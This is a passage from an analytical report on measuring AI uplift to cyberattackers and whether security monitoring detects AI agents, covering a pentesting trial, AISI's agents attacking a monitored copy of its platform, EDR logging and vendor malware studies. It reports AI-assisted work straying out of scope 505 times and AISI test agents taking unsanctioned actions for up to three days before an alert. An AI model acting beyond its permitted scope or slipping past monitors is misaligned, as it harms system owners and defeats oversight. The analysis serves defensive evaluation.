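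Predictions are harder to get right. Irregular estimates the difficulty of each FrontierCyber challenge before any model attempts it, using features such as the system's complexity and how thoroughly others have already searched it for flaws. If these estimates ranked the challenges well, success rates would fall as the rated difficulty rose. Sol's rose slightly, from 14% on Easy to 15% on Medium and 17% on Hard. Astra did better on Easy (63%) than on the other two, as expected, but it also did better on Hard (39%) than on Medium (30%). Irregular accepts that individual predictions can be wrong and revises its difficulty scores after the runs. Experts forecasting what criminals will do with a new model have much less chance to correct their predictions.

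The choice of experts also affects the assessment. Vulnerability researchers are well placed to judge whether an exploit is new and how hard it was to write. An analyst who responds to EDR alerts might pay more attention to what the attacker does after getting in, and whether it would stand out from normal activity. OpenAI describes its assessors only as internal experts, and the tests it gave them were about exploits.

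A survey by Yu and colleagues shows how loosely people can use the word "expert". They questioned 167 people with experience of penetration testing (attacking a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses). The median respondent had three years of hands-on experience, and 38% did not work in a security role. For the stage after the initial break-in, 38% of those who answered thought that AI tools could do the work alone or with limited human checking. The other 62% might be better judges or just more cautious, but the survey results don't show which.

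Time and access can matter as much as skill in an expert assessment. Astra needed 29 hours to produce its first browser exploit, so a one-day test would have missed it. Outside assessors depend on the developer for early access to the model, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, its reasoning logs. An assessor who receives only the public product may measure how often the model refuses rather than what it can do.

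According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish to protect confidential information and check the facts. These terms are understandable for work on an unreleased model, but they let OpenAI read a report on its own model before it is published and ask for changes.

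Irregular also has commercial interests. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes the company as a partner of OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that AI developers need harder tests, which Irregular sells. Having several clients makes the company less dependent on any one of them, but no less dependent on the AI industry as a whole.

OpenAI gave Astra its highest danger rating, which delayed parts of the model's development and release. The outside company reported the more reassuring result, on hardened targets, and OpenAI printed it in the system card. This does not fit the obvious suspicion about paid assessors very well, since one would expect a developer to play down the danger and an independent assessor to emphasise it. OpenAI's incentives were mixed, though, because a high rating also advertises a model's power. The better reason to want independent experts is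 that they could check OpenAI's generalisation from two examples to "many", which it made on its own.

### Trials with and without a model

Controlled trials of uplift depend much less on opinion. Meta ran an early one with Llama 3 in 2024 and found no significant benefit, but that result is now only of historical interest. The larger trial by Aguirre and colleagues also found mostly insignificant effects.

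The 128 findings that the two specialists rated come from a newer trial, which Yu and colleagues published in November 2026. They recruited 40 people, paired them mainly by experience in penetration testing, and randomly assigned one person in each pair to work with AI and the other without it. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network, which had an outward-facing zone and several internal networks that nobody could reach directly from outside. The AI group used Claude Code running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused authorised security work.

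Participants had no flag to find and instead reported any weaknesses they could demonstrate. The researchers checked each report against the record of the participant's actions. Findings earned from one point, for information with no proven use to an attacker, to eight points, for complete control of a machine or its main function.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 66.0 | 26.8 |
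| Median score | 56.5 | 13.0 |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Participants with a finding on an internal machine | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Participants who attacked something out of scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Total out-of-scope actions | 505 | 8 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both the higher score and more findings. This is strong evidence of uplift, although AI did not replace skill. A participant without AI had the highest score in the trial, 158, while the best AI-assisted participant scored 135. The group without AI also made 16 findings that the AI group missed, 11 of them in the top two severity levels.

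Yu and colleagues also let the same AI system attack the network with no human involved. It scored 76, more than the average person using it, but never got into an internal machine. Of the 20 people who worked with the system, 13 got further into the network than it did alone. The researchers report only one run without a human, so the comparison is at most suggestive. It illustrates how a total score can obscure how far the attacker got, which matters most to a defender.

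Several differences could explain why this trial found so much more uplift than the one by Aguirre and colleagues. Half of the AI group in that trial met refusals, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages. The main measure was whether a participant completed a whole attack chain, so someone who got much further with AI but didn't finish would not have counted as a success. Participants also used chatbots, whereas Claude Code can run commands itself. Later models probably made the biggest difference, as the retest by Sperisen and colleagues suggests.

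In the newer trial, the out-of-scope actions are the most relevant to detection. Participants had permission to attack only certain machines, and the AI group broke that limit 505 times. Four people accounted for 87% of these actions, but the problem was common even without them. On a monitored network, each unnecessary scan or login attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the attack, so the AI may have made its users easier to catch as well as more effective. However, the trial did not measure detection, and people worried about alerts might have restricted the model more. Participants intervened in the model's work 1,131 times, including 243 times to restrict it or stop what it was doing.

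## AI agents in a monitored cloud system

In 2026, AISI let AI agents attack a copy of its own research platform. Unlike AISI's ranges, which have no defenders, the copy had the usual monitoring running, so the exercise produced a little evidence on whether security products notice AI agents. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published on 7 July, describes the exercise. AISI's aim was to find and fix faults, and the paper has only one paragraph on detection.

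### Starting access, methods and cost

AISI's researchers use this platform for work that includes running untrusted code, as AISI explained when it released its engineering playbook in June. The agents attacked a staging copy, a separate duplicate for testing. It held no real data, and an attack on it couldn't disrupt anyone's work. According to AISI, the copy had exactly the same detection systems and defences as the live platform.

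The exercise lasted two weeks. AISI assumed an attacker who could already run commands on a developer's virtual machine with an ordinary researcher's permissions. This could be a dishonest employee or a criminal with a stolen login. The attacker's goals were to gain extra permissions, reach other researchers' data and steal credentials. Because the attacker started with access, the exercise provides no evidence about whether the monitoring would have caught the original break-in.

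AISI used several frontier models in three ways. In the first, a commercial coding agent read the platform's private source code and reported possible weaknesses. In the second, an autonomous agent worked inside the staging copy and tried to read information that should be off limits to a researcher. In the third, a security researcher directed a coding agent, approved each action before it ran and followed up the best leads by hand.

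Reading the code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or not exploitable, and sorting through them took the most staff time. The other two approaches both found the exercise's main result, a previously unknown fault that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it, and they have since fixed it. One model found it using under £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens, not counting staff time. Those prices would hardly deter an attacker, so the risk of getting caught matters more.

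Monitoring can't help much against the first approach, because an attacker who has a copy of the code can analyse it elsewhere. The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a larger project of this kind. Teams from nine government organisations used AI to scan public code for a month, spent £13,000 on tokens and reported 407 weaknesses, some of which they already knew about. Anyone could have downloaded the same code and run a similar search without accessing a government system.

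### One set of agents, two detection results

AISI ran two monitoring systems, which it does not name. The first, a basic commercial alerting system, did not flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. The second, more advanced system scanned the cloud environment from outside and had a lightweight sensor on the machines. It flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour as anomalous, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected network traffic.

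Whether an attack is detected depends on the monitoring product and its settings as well as on the attack, so the question can only be answered for a particular product. If two evaluators had each seen the output of only one system, one would have reported that AI agents can work through a monitored cloud platform unnoticed, and the other that monitoring detects them. Both would have based their reports on genuine field records.

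The basic system could have missed the activity because it never received the relevant data, had no rule for the activity, or had too high a threshold for an alert. AISI doesn't report which. The cause matters to an organisation with the same system, which can lower a threshold in an afternoon but may have to buy another product to get the data. The two results may not even use the same standard, because "anomalous" is a weaker claim than "security event".

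The choice of logs alone can change what a defender can establish. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 56 attacks from published reports and generated 16.4 million log records for them. Of the attack actions that the full logs could establish, 70.1% required at least two records. For instance, one record might show that a file appeared, and another might identify the program that created it. A product that collects only one of these records can't show what happened, even though its data is accurate. The logs are synthetic, so the exact percentage may not hold for a real company.

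Established products also differ widely in how many alerts they produce for the same attack. *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, from the technology advisory firm Forrester, compares the 11 vendors in MITRE's 2025 test, which was MITRE's first to include a simulated attack on cloud infrastructure. CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced a handful of alerts in each scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds. Forrester notes that the products with few alerts did not necessarily detect less, because some combine related alerts into a single case.

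MITRE also dropped one test because it was too hard to distinguish the attack from legitimate administration. AISI's monitoring faced a similar problem, since an attacker with a researcher's login can do many things that researchers do every day. Detection may have been easier than usual on the staging copy, because it had the live platform's defences but presumably much less everyday activity for an attack to blend into.

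### What AISI did not report

AISI does not report how many alerts the advanced system raised or what share of the agents' actions triggered one, so "some of the aggressive behaviour" could mean two alerts or two hundred. Given the differences in MITRE's test, a count would also need an explanation of how the product groups its alerts.

The time to detection is also missing. Later that month, AISI's test agents took unsanctioned actions, which AISI dated to between 25 and 28 July. Its monitoring raised the alert on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour, but the activity had already gone on for up to three days. Describing this case only as "detected" would be correct but would omit most of what a victim would care about, including how long the activity lasted.

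AISI didn't compare its AI agents with a human attacker starting from the same access, so the exercise can't show whether agents are easier or harder to catch than people. Results from elsewhere can't replace that comparison because defenders differ so much. In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA described two simulated attacks its staff had carried out at the same time, with similar methods, on two organisations that run critical infrastructure. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), one organisation missed the whole operation. The other isolated the affected workstations within 2 to 20 minutes, and CISA could continue only because its contacts there let it back in. If CISA had used AI agents at the first organisation and people at the second, the results would have looked like strong evidence that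 AI is stealthy.

AISI does not state whether an alert would have stopped the attack. CISA's first organisation had alerts, but thousands of false alarms obscured them, and its analysts dismissed a real one as false. CISA attributed the difference between the two organisations to people and processes. It isn't clear whether anyone was watching AISI's alerts as they came in, or whether the flagged behaviour was part of the successful attack. If all the alerts came from failed attempts, an attacker who already knew the successful route might not have triggered any.

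These omissions are understandable in a project meant to find faults, and AISI deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering result about its own monitoring. AISI plans to repeat the exercise as models change, but its blog listed no repeat by late October.

### Why commercial EDR is hard to measure with

One way to supply the missing numbers is to attack a laboratory network that runs a commercial EDR product and count what the product catches. Prinos and Brush (2026) tried something close to this in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, but had trouble with the counting. They work for Horizon3.ai, which sells an automated attack-testing program called NodeZero. Over nine days in May 2026, they ran NodeZero 20 times against eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, which combines EDR with other kinds of monitoring. They mainly wanted to develop a way to test AI models that choose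 Defender's settings. NodeZero kept its own log of the attacks, so they could compare that log with Defender's record.

This is difficult partly because Defender keeps records for security analysts, who don't want many identical rows. For one family of blocking rules, it logs at most one event per process per hour, with the time of the first. The table shows how this limit affected the logs for two rules that the AI models switched on.

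| Rule | Matching attacker actions | Events Defender logged | Events as a share of actions | Blocks logged within a minute of a matching action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against credential theft | 370 | 55 | 15% | 0 |
| Against certain remote commands | 66 | 47 | 71% | 0 |

Neither percentage is a detection rate. Prinos and Brush found that mostly ordinary Windows processes had triggered the credential rule, though they write "predominantly" in one place and "entirely" in another. The 15% therefore counts harmless activity as attacks, which makes it too high, but the hourly limit may also have hidden real detections, which would make it too low. The zeros are just as ambiguous. Nobody could have found these problems without the attacker's log and a close look at each event.

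Prinos and Brush also report that 13% of Defender's interventions were missing from its telemetry. This percentage is based on 15 cases in which NodeZero had delivered a program and something stopped it from running; two were missing. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 38%, so the finding shows that such gaps exist, but only roughly how common they are.

The detection rates in the summary table also rely on a questionable count of events. Defender detected between 86% and 100% of the events in each test the table covers, but one of those tests has 3,479 events, more than NodeZero logged in all 20 tests together. Many of those events must have come from Defender's own records, which would raise its detection rate.

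#### Automatic responses

Defender also has an automated layer that can restrict a user account or isolate a machine without waiting for an analyst. Customers can change how much it does automatically and exempt particular accounts, but they can't see why it acted in a given case. In the 16 tests that followed a change of settings, this layer accounted for 4,707 of the 4,758 recorded blocks, so the total almost entirely measures Microsoft's automation rather than the AI models' performance. The rules the models chose accounted for the other 51, though that number is probably too low because of the hourly limit.

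The automated layer was also inconsistent. On 18 May it made 111 blocks in a baseline test, with none of the optional rules switched on. Two days later, in the same laboratory and with the same settings, it made 991. Two other baseline tests, which Prinos and Brush ran after they began clearing old alerts between attacks, produced 2 and 71 blocks.

Leftover alerts probably explain part of this, because they raise a machine's risk score and make the automated layer more aggressive. NodeZero also doesn't take the same route each time, and Microsoft may have changed something on its side. The study can't separate these causes. In some early runs, Defender shut the attack down so quickly that the researchers got almost no data.

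Microsoft updates Defender's cloud protection independently of the customer's settings, so Prinos and Brush turned it off to reduce the drift. This made the experiment more controlled but less like an ordinary office, where that protection may stop the file. Vendor updates would also make AISI's exercise harder to repeat.

AI is also starting to generate some of the alerts in detection records. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes an AI component that added its own alerts in 15% of the incidents it investigated. Customers graded 1,088 of these alerts and judged about 80% correct. Such alerts may well be useful to a busy analyst, but a researcher who counts them as observed facts would include some of the model's wrong inferences.

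#### Differences between vendors

Prinos and Brush tested one product, with one attack program, on one small network, so their results are weak evidence about other vendors' products. CrowdStrike and SentinelOne also sell products with closed, automated parts, but they vary in how much control they give customers. Horizon3.ai has an obvious interest in showing that companies need attack testing, but its product isn't needed for the study's most useful recommendation, which is to check what the EDR recorded against an independent log from the attacker's side. AISI is in a good position to do this because Inspect, the framework it used for its autonomous agent, keeps detailed logs of each run.

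Public comparisons between vendors have become less complete. According to Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, 30 vendors took part in MITRE's enterprise test in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft was among those that withdrew, so the latest round has no results for the product that Prinos and Brush used.

SE Labs, a British testing company, expects to publish results in January 2027 from a new programme whose participants include CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos. The programme will distinguish products that interrupt an attack before serious harm from those that detect it but let the attacker continue, information that AISI's exercise did not provide. SE Labs uses human testers who imitate known hacking groups, so its results could give researchers a human baseline, but only for the product versions it tested.

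## Endpoint records in Palo Alto Networks' study of 405 samples

AISI and Horizon3.ai staged their own attacks. Security vendors also collect records of real attacks from their customers' computers. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, published an analysis of such records, Sara McBroom's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, on 25 August 2026.

Unit 42 checked how many of 405 files with some link to AI had turned up on customers' machines. Twelve had, and Palo Alto Networks' EDR product, Cortex XDR, had raised an alert for each one. Unit 42 concluded that AI changes how attackers write malware but does not help it evade detection. That may well be true of most AI-written malware so far, but detecting 12 out of 12 files is much weaker evidence for this conclusion than it seems.

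### From 405 files to 12

Unit 42 compiled the list from published research, VirusTotal, and reports from WildFire, the company's cloud service for running suspicious files in isolation. It deliberately set broad criteria. A file qualified if AI was a working part of it, played a role in its delivery, or merely appeared in its branding. The list therefore ranges from ransomware that queries a language model to cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the file name.

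Unit 42 identified each file by its hash and searched the company's records for exact matches. Its endpoint search excluded customer accounts set up for testing.

| Records searched | Period | Files found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex XDR on customers' computers | December 2024 to June 2025 | 12 of 405 | 3.0% |
| Files that firewalls or Cortex XDR sent to WildFire | June 2024 to June 2025 | about 15 to 20 of 405 | about 4% |
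| Cortex XDR alerts | not given separately | 12 of 12 | 100% |

The 3.0% is the share of listed files that reached a protected computer. It is not a detection rate, and it counts each file once, whether the file reached one computer or thousands.

Unit 42 says about 97% of the files exist only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal, but its own network records don't quite fit this. Even if the 15 to 20 files in those records include all 12 endpoint files, at least three others had reached a customer's network. The larger problem is that Palo Alto Networks can tell only whether its own customers' products recorded a file during those months. A file they did not record may still have reached another vendor's customers or computers with no security product.

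Unit 42 doesn't report when each of the 405 files first appeared either. A file written after June 2025 could not have reached an endpoint during the period Unit 42 searched, but it would still count towards the 97%.

### The 393 files that Unit 42 did not find on endpoints

Unit 42 sorts these files into three groups, the largest of which is demonstrations by researchers. Many of these are set up to attack only the computer they run on or a private network, and many produce detailed debugging messages that a criminal would remove. One type of ransomware demands payment to an address from which nobody could collect the money. Often the only upload of a file came from a research organisation or university.

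The second group comes from organisations testing their own defences with AI malware they had read about. Unit 42 recognised these tests because the same organisation uploaded the same file repeatedly within a short time, often during office hours. The third group is ordinary malware posing as an AI product.

Unit 42 doesn't give the size of any group. The size of the third matters because, as Unit 42 acknowledges, the files in it are real threats to the people who download them. If there were 20 of them, Unit 42's description of the list as overwhelmingly research and testing would be fair, but if there were 150, a large part of the 97% would be criminal malware that Palo Alto Networks' customers happened not to encounter.

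Upload histories are also an imperfect guide to who made a file, because criminals submit their own work to VirusTotal too. Whoever wrote the most common malware among the 12 probably did so.

### What the 12 files were

The 12 files belong to five families, meaning groups of malware with a common origin.

| Family | Files | Link to AI, according to Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Several research teams think a model helped write it |
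| Recipe Lister | 1 | Poses as an AI application |
| Oyster, which gives attackers hidden access | 1 | Attackers use AI to write the code that delivers such malware |
| Rhadamanthys, which steals information | 1 | Arrived through an infection chain that used AI |
| Fake component of a Chinese security product | 1 | Arrived alongside AI-branded bait |

The study's text refers to seven FunkSec variants, but its table of hashes lists eight. The table is probably right, because eight plus the other four files makes 12.

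#### FunkSec

The ransomware group FunkSec is the study's best evidence on AI-written code. According to Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025), the group emerged in late 2024 and claimed more than 85 victims that December, more than any other group. Those claims are doubtful because Check Point found that some of the data FunkSec leaked came from older leaks, and The Record, a news site, noted that none of the victims on FunkSec's website had publicly confirmed an attack.

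Check Point thinks the malware's author was inexperienced and probably had help from AI. The comments in the group's code are in perfect English, while its other writing is in very basic English. The group also linked its ransomware to AI in its messages and released a chatbot for criminal work. This evidence is circumstantial but fairly convincing. Unit 42 adds that seven builds in six days suggest AI-assisted development, but this is weaker evidence because programmers often rebuild a program several times a day.

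All eight FunkSec hashes in Unit 42's table were among the nine that Check Point published on 10 January 2025, within days of the files being built. Unit 42 doesn't report when customers' machines encountered the files. If that happened after 10 January, Cortex XDR could have recognised them from Check Point's public list.

The overlap also raises the possibility that some of the encounters were tests. A company's security staff might have downloaded the published files to see whether Cortex XDR would catch them, and Unit 42 found that organisations do this. It excluded test accounts and classified all 12 files as genuine criminal activity, but it doesn't explain how it would recognise a test run from an ordinary account.

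The date of detection could matter for FunkSec's file, one of the eight. The group's operators boasted that only three antivirus engines on VirusTotal had flagged it, and Check Point confirmed that this was true when the file was uploaded. Cortex XDR might have caught the file that day, but Unit 42's figures would be the same if the first detection had come in June.

#### Recipe Lister and the other three

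Recipe Lister was by far the most widespread file, reaching more than 50 organisations and setting off more than 9,600 alerts. Unit 42 calls it a "trojanized AI application" and concludes from this case that AI brands are effective bait.

It is unclear whether Recipe Lister had anything to do with AI branding. In June 2025, security5magics' *TamperedChef* (2025) analysed a file with the same hash and described it as a recipe finder that let users look up a dish, watch a video and download a PDF. The analysis mentions no AI feature, and the name doesn't suggest one.

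AI may have helped to make Recipe Lister or its website. Another Unit 42 report, on malware disguised as everyday software, places the company that signed Recipe Lister in a cluster of more than 3,300 files. The programs in that cluster differ so much that Unit 42 suspects either several development teams or some use of generative AI. It is more confident that AI produced much of the clusters' distribution websites. None of this establishes who or what wrote Recipe Lister, and its 9,600 alerts all concern a single file, so they provide very little information about AI-written code.

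The remaining three samples have even weaker links to AI. Criminals have used Rhadamanthys since 2022, and its makers sell it under several pricing plans, according to Proofpoint's *Operation Endgame Quakes Rhadamanthys*. AI was involved in how this copy was delivered, not in the program that Cortex XDR detected. Unit 42 included the fake security component for a similar reason. For Oyster, Unit 42 makes a general statement about how attackers use AI but gives no evidence about this particular file.

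So only FunkSec's eight files, which probably all came from one author, come with specific evidence that a model helped write them. Unit 42 also doesn't describe any of the 12 as querying a model while running. The list included malware that does, but apparently none of it reached an endpoint. The claim that AI doesn't change how malware executes is most doubtful for that malware, and the endpoint records therefore don't test it there.

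### Whether 3% is low

Unit 42 calls the gap between 405 and 12 "the most important number in this analysis". Its importance depends on whether ordinary malware reaches customers much more often, but Unit 42 did not run the same search on ordinary malware.

An older study provides a rough substitute. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) covered a year of VirusTotal submissions from 2021 and a large security vendor's records from tens of millions of Windows devices. The vendor's records contained 1.8% of the files that at least one antivirus engine had flagged and 1.2% of those that at least four had flagged.

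By that standard, 3.0% is not low. The comparison is loose, because the vendor, the years and the way of choosing files all differ. The sample is also small, and a standard 95% confidence interval for 12 in 405 is about 1.7% to 5.1%, which includes the older study's 1.8%. But the comparison is enough to show that a malicious file in a public collection usually doesn't turn up among one vendor's customers, whether or not AI was involved. The 97% is a good reason not to treat the number of AI malware samples on VirusTotal as a number of attacks, but it isn't evidence that criminals who use AI do worse than those who don't.

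The press coverage did not make this distinction. SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* reported that about 97% of the samples never reached a real target. Its title compares success rates, but Unit 42 had not measured how often malware succeeds with or without AI. The article also omitted the dates of the records, so a reader would naturally have assumed that they covered the summer of 2026.

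### What a list of hashes leaves out

If a criminal sends a slightly different file to each victim, the hash of one file won't match any of the others.

Unit 42 counted over 4,000 files and about 12,000 instances at its customers across three similar clusters, one of which includes Recipe Lister's signer. The makers typically released a new build every one to four weeks. Of all these files, only Recipe Lister is among the 12 in the August study. In a separate investigation, Unit 42 identified more than 10,000 distinct files from another criminal operation, all versions of a program that installs other malware. Counting families or campaigns instead of hashes could have produced a very different estimate of how much AI-linked malware reaches customers.

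Palo Alto Networks made much the same point in its advertising when it warned, in *Cortex XDR Scores Perfect 100% in SE Labs 2026 Ransomware Test* (August 2026), that attackers use AI to alter their files faster than traditional signatures can track them. If that's right, a fixed list of hashes is an especially poor way to count AI-assisted malware. The warning doesn't contradict Unit 42's conclusion about detection, because Cortex XDR doesn't rely on signatures alone.

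The list also leaves out files that nobody has shared or recognised. Van Liebergen and colleagues found 11.9 million files that the vendor had detected as malicious but that were absent from their year of VirusTotal data. They looked up a random million of them, and 89.1% had never been submitted to VirusTotal. WildFire's reports may fill some of this gap for Palo Alto Networks' own customers. But a file got onto Unit 42's list only if someone obtained it, judged it malicious and noticed a connection with AI. That connection would probably go unnoticed if a model wrote the code competently, the code had no odd comments and its author did not boast about it.

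This selection affects the 12 out of 12 even more than the 3%. Unit 42 searched for files on endpoints separately from alerts, so it could in principle have exposed a failure by finding a listed file that had triggered no alert. But somebody else would first have had to identify a file that Cortex XDR had missed.

The test is partly circular because WildFire, the company's own analysis system, was a source of the list and also supplies verdicts to Cortex XDR. Some files may have been on the list because WildFire had already analysed them. Unit 42 doesn't report how many files came from each source.

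### How little 12 out of 12 proves

Even an unbiased sample of 12 would leave a lot of uncertainty. If a product had a 90% chance of catching each AI-linked file, independently of the others, it would still catch all 12 about 28% of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28).

The exact 95% confidence interval includes every detection rate that would produce 12 detections out of 12 at least 2.5% of the time. The lowest such rate is about 74%, from solving p¹² = 0.025. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derived the same kind of bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect, and warned against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. Here, a missed file corresponds to a side effect.

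The files are not independent, however. FunkSec's eight variants share a codebase, so a product that recognises one will probably recognise the rest. If we count each of the five families as one independent case, the equation becomes p⁵ = 0.025, and the lower bound falls to about 48%.

| Independent cases, all detected | Lowest detection rate in the 95% interval | Chance of a perfect score if the true rate is 80% |
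|---|---|---|
| 12 files | 74% | 7% |
| 5 families | 48% | 33% |

For code that a model helped write, there may be only one independent case, FunkSec, which is too few to give a useful bound. Unit 42 would have needed 72 independent cases without a miss to show with this method that the rate is at least 95%, and 368 to show that it is at least 99%.

These bounds are generous to Unit 42 because they account for random sampling error but not for the sample's bias towards files that people already knew about.

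A detection rate also has to be compared with a baseline. Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex XDR is the Only Endpoint Security Market Leader to Achieve 99%* reports that the product scored 99% for both threat prevention and response in a test by AV-Comparatives, an independent laboratory. If Cortex XDR stopped about 99% of ordinary attacks but only 90% of attacks using AI, the attacks using AI would get through ten times as often. Twelve files could easily be too few to show this difference.

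Unit 42 also counts files rather than encounters, so a file that set off an alert on one computer and escaped notice on another would still count as detected. Unit 42 states that Recipe Lister never ran successfully on a protected computer. It reports an alert for every FunkSec variant that executed, but an alert about ransomware that is already running is less reassuring than a block. The published counts cover only alerts, although the study's summary claims that the company's products blocked every file on its way to a customer.

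### A 14-month delay

The records end in June 2025, nearly 14 months before Unit 42 published them under a title that includes "August 2026". Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra did not exist when customers encountered these files. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would double three times in 14 months, to about eight times as long.

FunkSec's author built the variants even earlier, in January 2025. Whatever model the author used, its failure to produce undetectable ransomware is poor evidence about the models criminals can use now.

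Two Unit 42 managers gave more recent views in *AI, Automation and Attacks*, an article that followed the team's February 2026 report on its investigations. Andy Piazza said that Unit 42 had not seen a meaningful shift in what AI-enabled attacks can do, though the article says this judgement will probably change as more attackers adopt AI. Richard Emerson described a case in which an AI agent, though not fully autonomous, worked through an extortion attack from beginning to end. Their comments suggest that the study's broad conclusion had not obviously failed by 2026, but they also show that Unit 42 had already seen a kind of attack that is missing from the 12 files. This is expert opinion, and it includes no count of how many such attacks Cortex XDR detected or missed.

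### Palo Alto Networks as its own examiner

Palo Alto Networks sells the product that the study evaluates, and the study recommends the company's products. Its researchers chose the files, searched the endpoint records and decided which encounters were genuine. The company published the 12 hashes and shared its findings with other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, but outsiders can't see the records they would need to check the alerts.

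A company's commercial interest affects which numbers it publishes, though it doesn't make those numbers wrong. If Cortex XDR had caught only seven of the 12, Unit 42 might have improved the product without publishing the result.

Trend Micro, a competitor, reached almost the opposite conclusion about AI and detection. In *EvilAI Operators Use AI-Generated Code and Fake Apps for Far-Reaching Attacks*, the company includes Recipe Lister in a campaign of fake software and argues that AI-written code helps malware get past security scanners. The two companies disagree partly because they mean different defences. Trend Micro emphasises scanners that inspect a file without running it, whereas Unit 42 credits a combination of methods. A model could make malware harder for those scanners to detect without getting it past the whole product.

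Trend Micro's evidence also lacks a comparison with similar malware written by people, and its case counts are inconsistent, with 56 cases for Europe but 58 for France alone. Both conclusions suit the companies that published them, since one tells customers that its existing product handles AI malware and the other warns of a new danger that its product can block.

Independent testing avoids some of these problems. SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Palo Alto Networks Cortex XDR* (2026) describes attacks that imitated recent ransomware groups and ran from an initial step, such as a phishing email, to the end. Palo Alto Networks reports that Cortex XDR scored 100%. SE Labs chose the attacks and knew how many it had launched, so it didn't need Cortex XDR's records to know what had happened. The test is better evidence that Cortex XDR is good at stopping ransomware, but it doesn't isolate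 the effect of AI.

Palo Alto Networks called independent validation "critical" when it announced that score. A year earlier, it had withdrawn from MITRE's 2025 evaluation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reported. Palo Alto Networks (2025) said it was changing its engineering and testing priorities, and pointed to its perfect detection scores in the two previous rounds. A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek distrusts such scores, partly because vendors may use settings that would be unrealistic in a customer's office. Unit 42's study has an advantage here because its alerts came from customers' own installations.

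### What survives the objections

The study is still evidence against the idea that any use of AI makes malware invisible. If Cortex XDR caught only half of such files, it would have had about a 3% chance of catching all five families, and a far smaller chance of catching 12 independent files. The evidence covers only files that somebody had already recognised, but customers do benefit when the product stops a known file.

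Unit 42's explanation is also fairly plausible without the statistics. Ransomware has to encrypt files whoever wrote it, and security software can look for that activity. Check Point's analysis supports this for FunkSec, which behaves much like other ransomware and is clumsier than most, repeating the same operations several times. The argument is weaker for malware that uses a model to choose its next action, because its behaviour may vary more between runs. The argument doesn't apply to help that a model gives on the attacker's own computer.

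The study gives companies that already run a well-configured EDR product a modest reason not to replace it because of headlines about AI malware. AI developers can learn less from it about how much AI helps attackers. FunkSec's author may not have been able to write working ransomware without a model. In that case the model helped a great deal, even if Cortex XDR caught every copy that reached its customers. Cortex XDR's alerts limited the damage on protected computers, but they would not have helped an organisation without such a product.

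## Malware collections in Arctic Wolf's study of 22,331 files

Unit 42's conclusion about detection depended on 12 files that had reached customers' computers, and Cortex XDR had raised an alert for every one. Arctic Wolf, another security company, gathered 22,331 files from malware repositories between February 2025 and February 2026, and 39% had no antivirus detections at the time. It doesn't report how many of the files reached anyone. The two results don't establish that antivirus software misses two-fifths of AI-written malware or that security products catch all of it.

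### Rules that search for traces of AI

Arctic Wolf selected the files with YARA rules, which describe patterns of text or bytes for a scanning tool to find. Many of the patterns were text that language models often produce, such as tutorial-style comments, numbered task lists and emojis. Others were signs that a program sends requests to a model while it runs.

| What the rule matched | Share of matches |
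|---|---|
| Emojis in batch files (Windows command scripts) and similar scripts | 30% |
| Packaged Python programs with signs of AI authorship | 18% |
| Emojis in any other code | 9% |
| Requests to a language model at run time | 8% |
| Access keys for AI services | 7% |
| Five other listed rules | 18% |

The listed rules add up to 90% of matches, and Arctic Wolf doesn't explain the other 10%. The two emoji rules together make up 39% of matches, a figure unrelated to the 39% of files that had no detections.

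Rules like these also match harmless code, because ordinary programmers use chatbots too and leave the same emojis in their scripts. SentinelOne's researchers had this problem when they searched a year of VirusTotal files for embedded access keys to AI services. They found over 7,000 files with more than 6,000 different keys, according to SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay*. Most of these were leaked keys in files that weren't malicious, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*.

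Arctic Wolf searched malware repositories, so its sample probably has a smaller share of harmless files. But it doesn't describe checking that all 22,331 files were malicious. Its analysts read 92 scripts by hand, about 0.4% of the total, and chose them for variety, so the 92 are a poor guide to the rest.

The rules also miss AI-written malware that no longer has these traces. In an interview for *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, described tidy comments and emojis as signs of AI in scripts. But compiling source code into a finished program removes the comments, and an author who edits a model's output may also remove them. Arctic Wolf's collection therefore probably overrepresents careless authors.

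### How reliably anyone can tell that AI wrote a file

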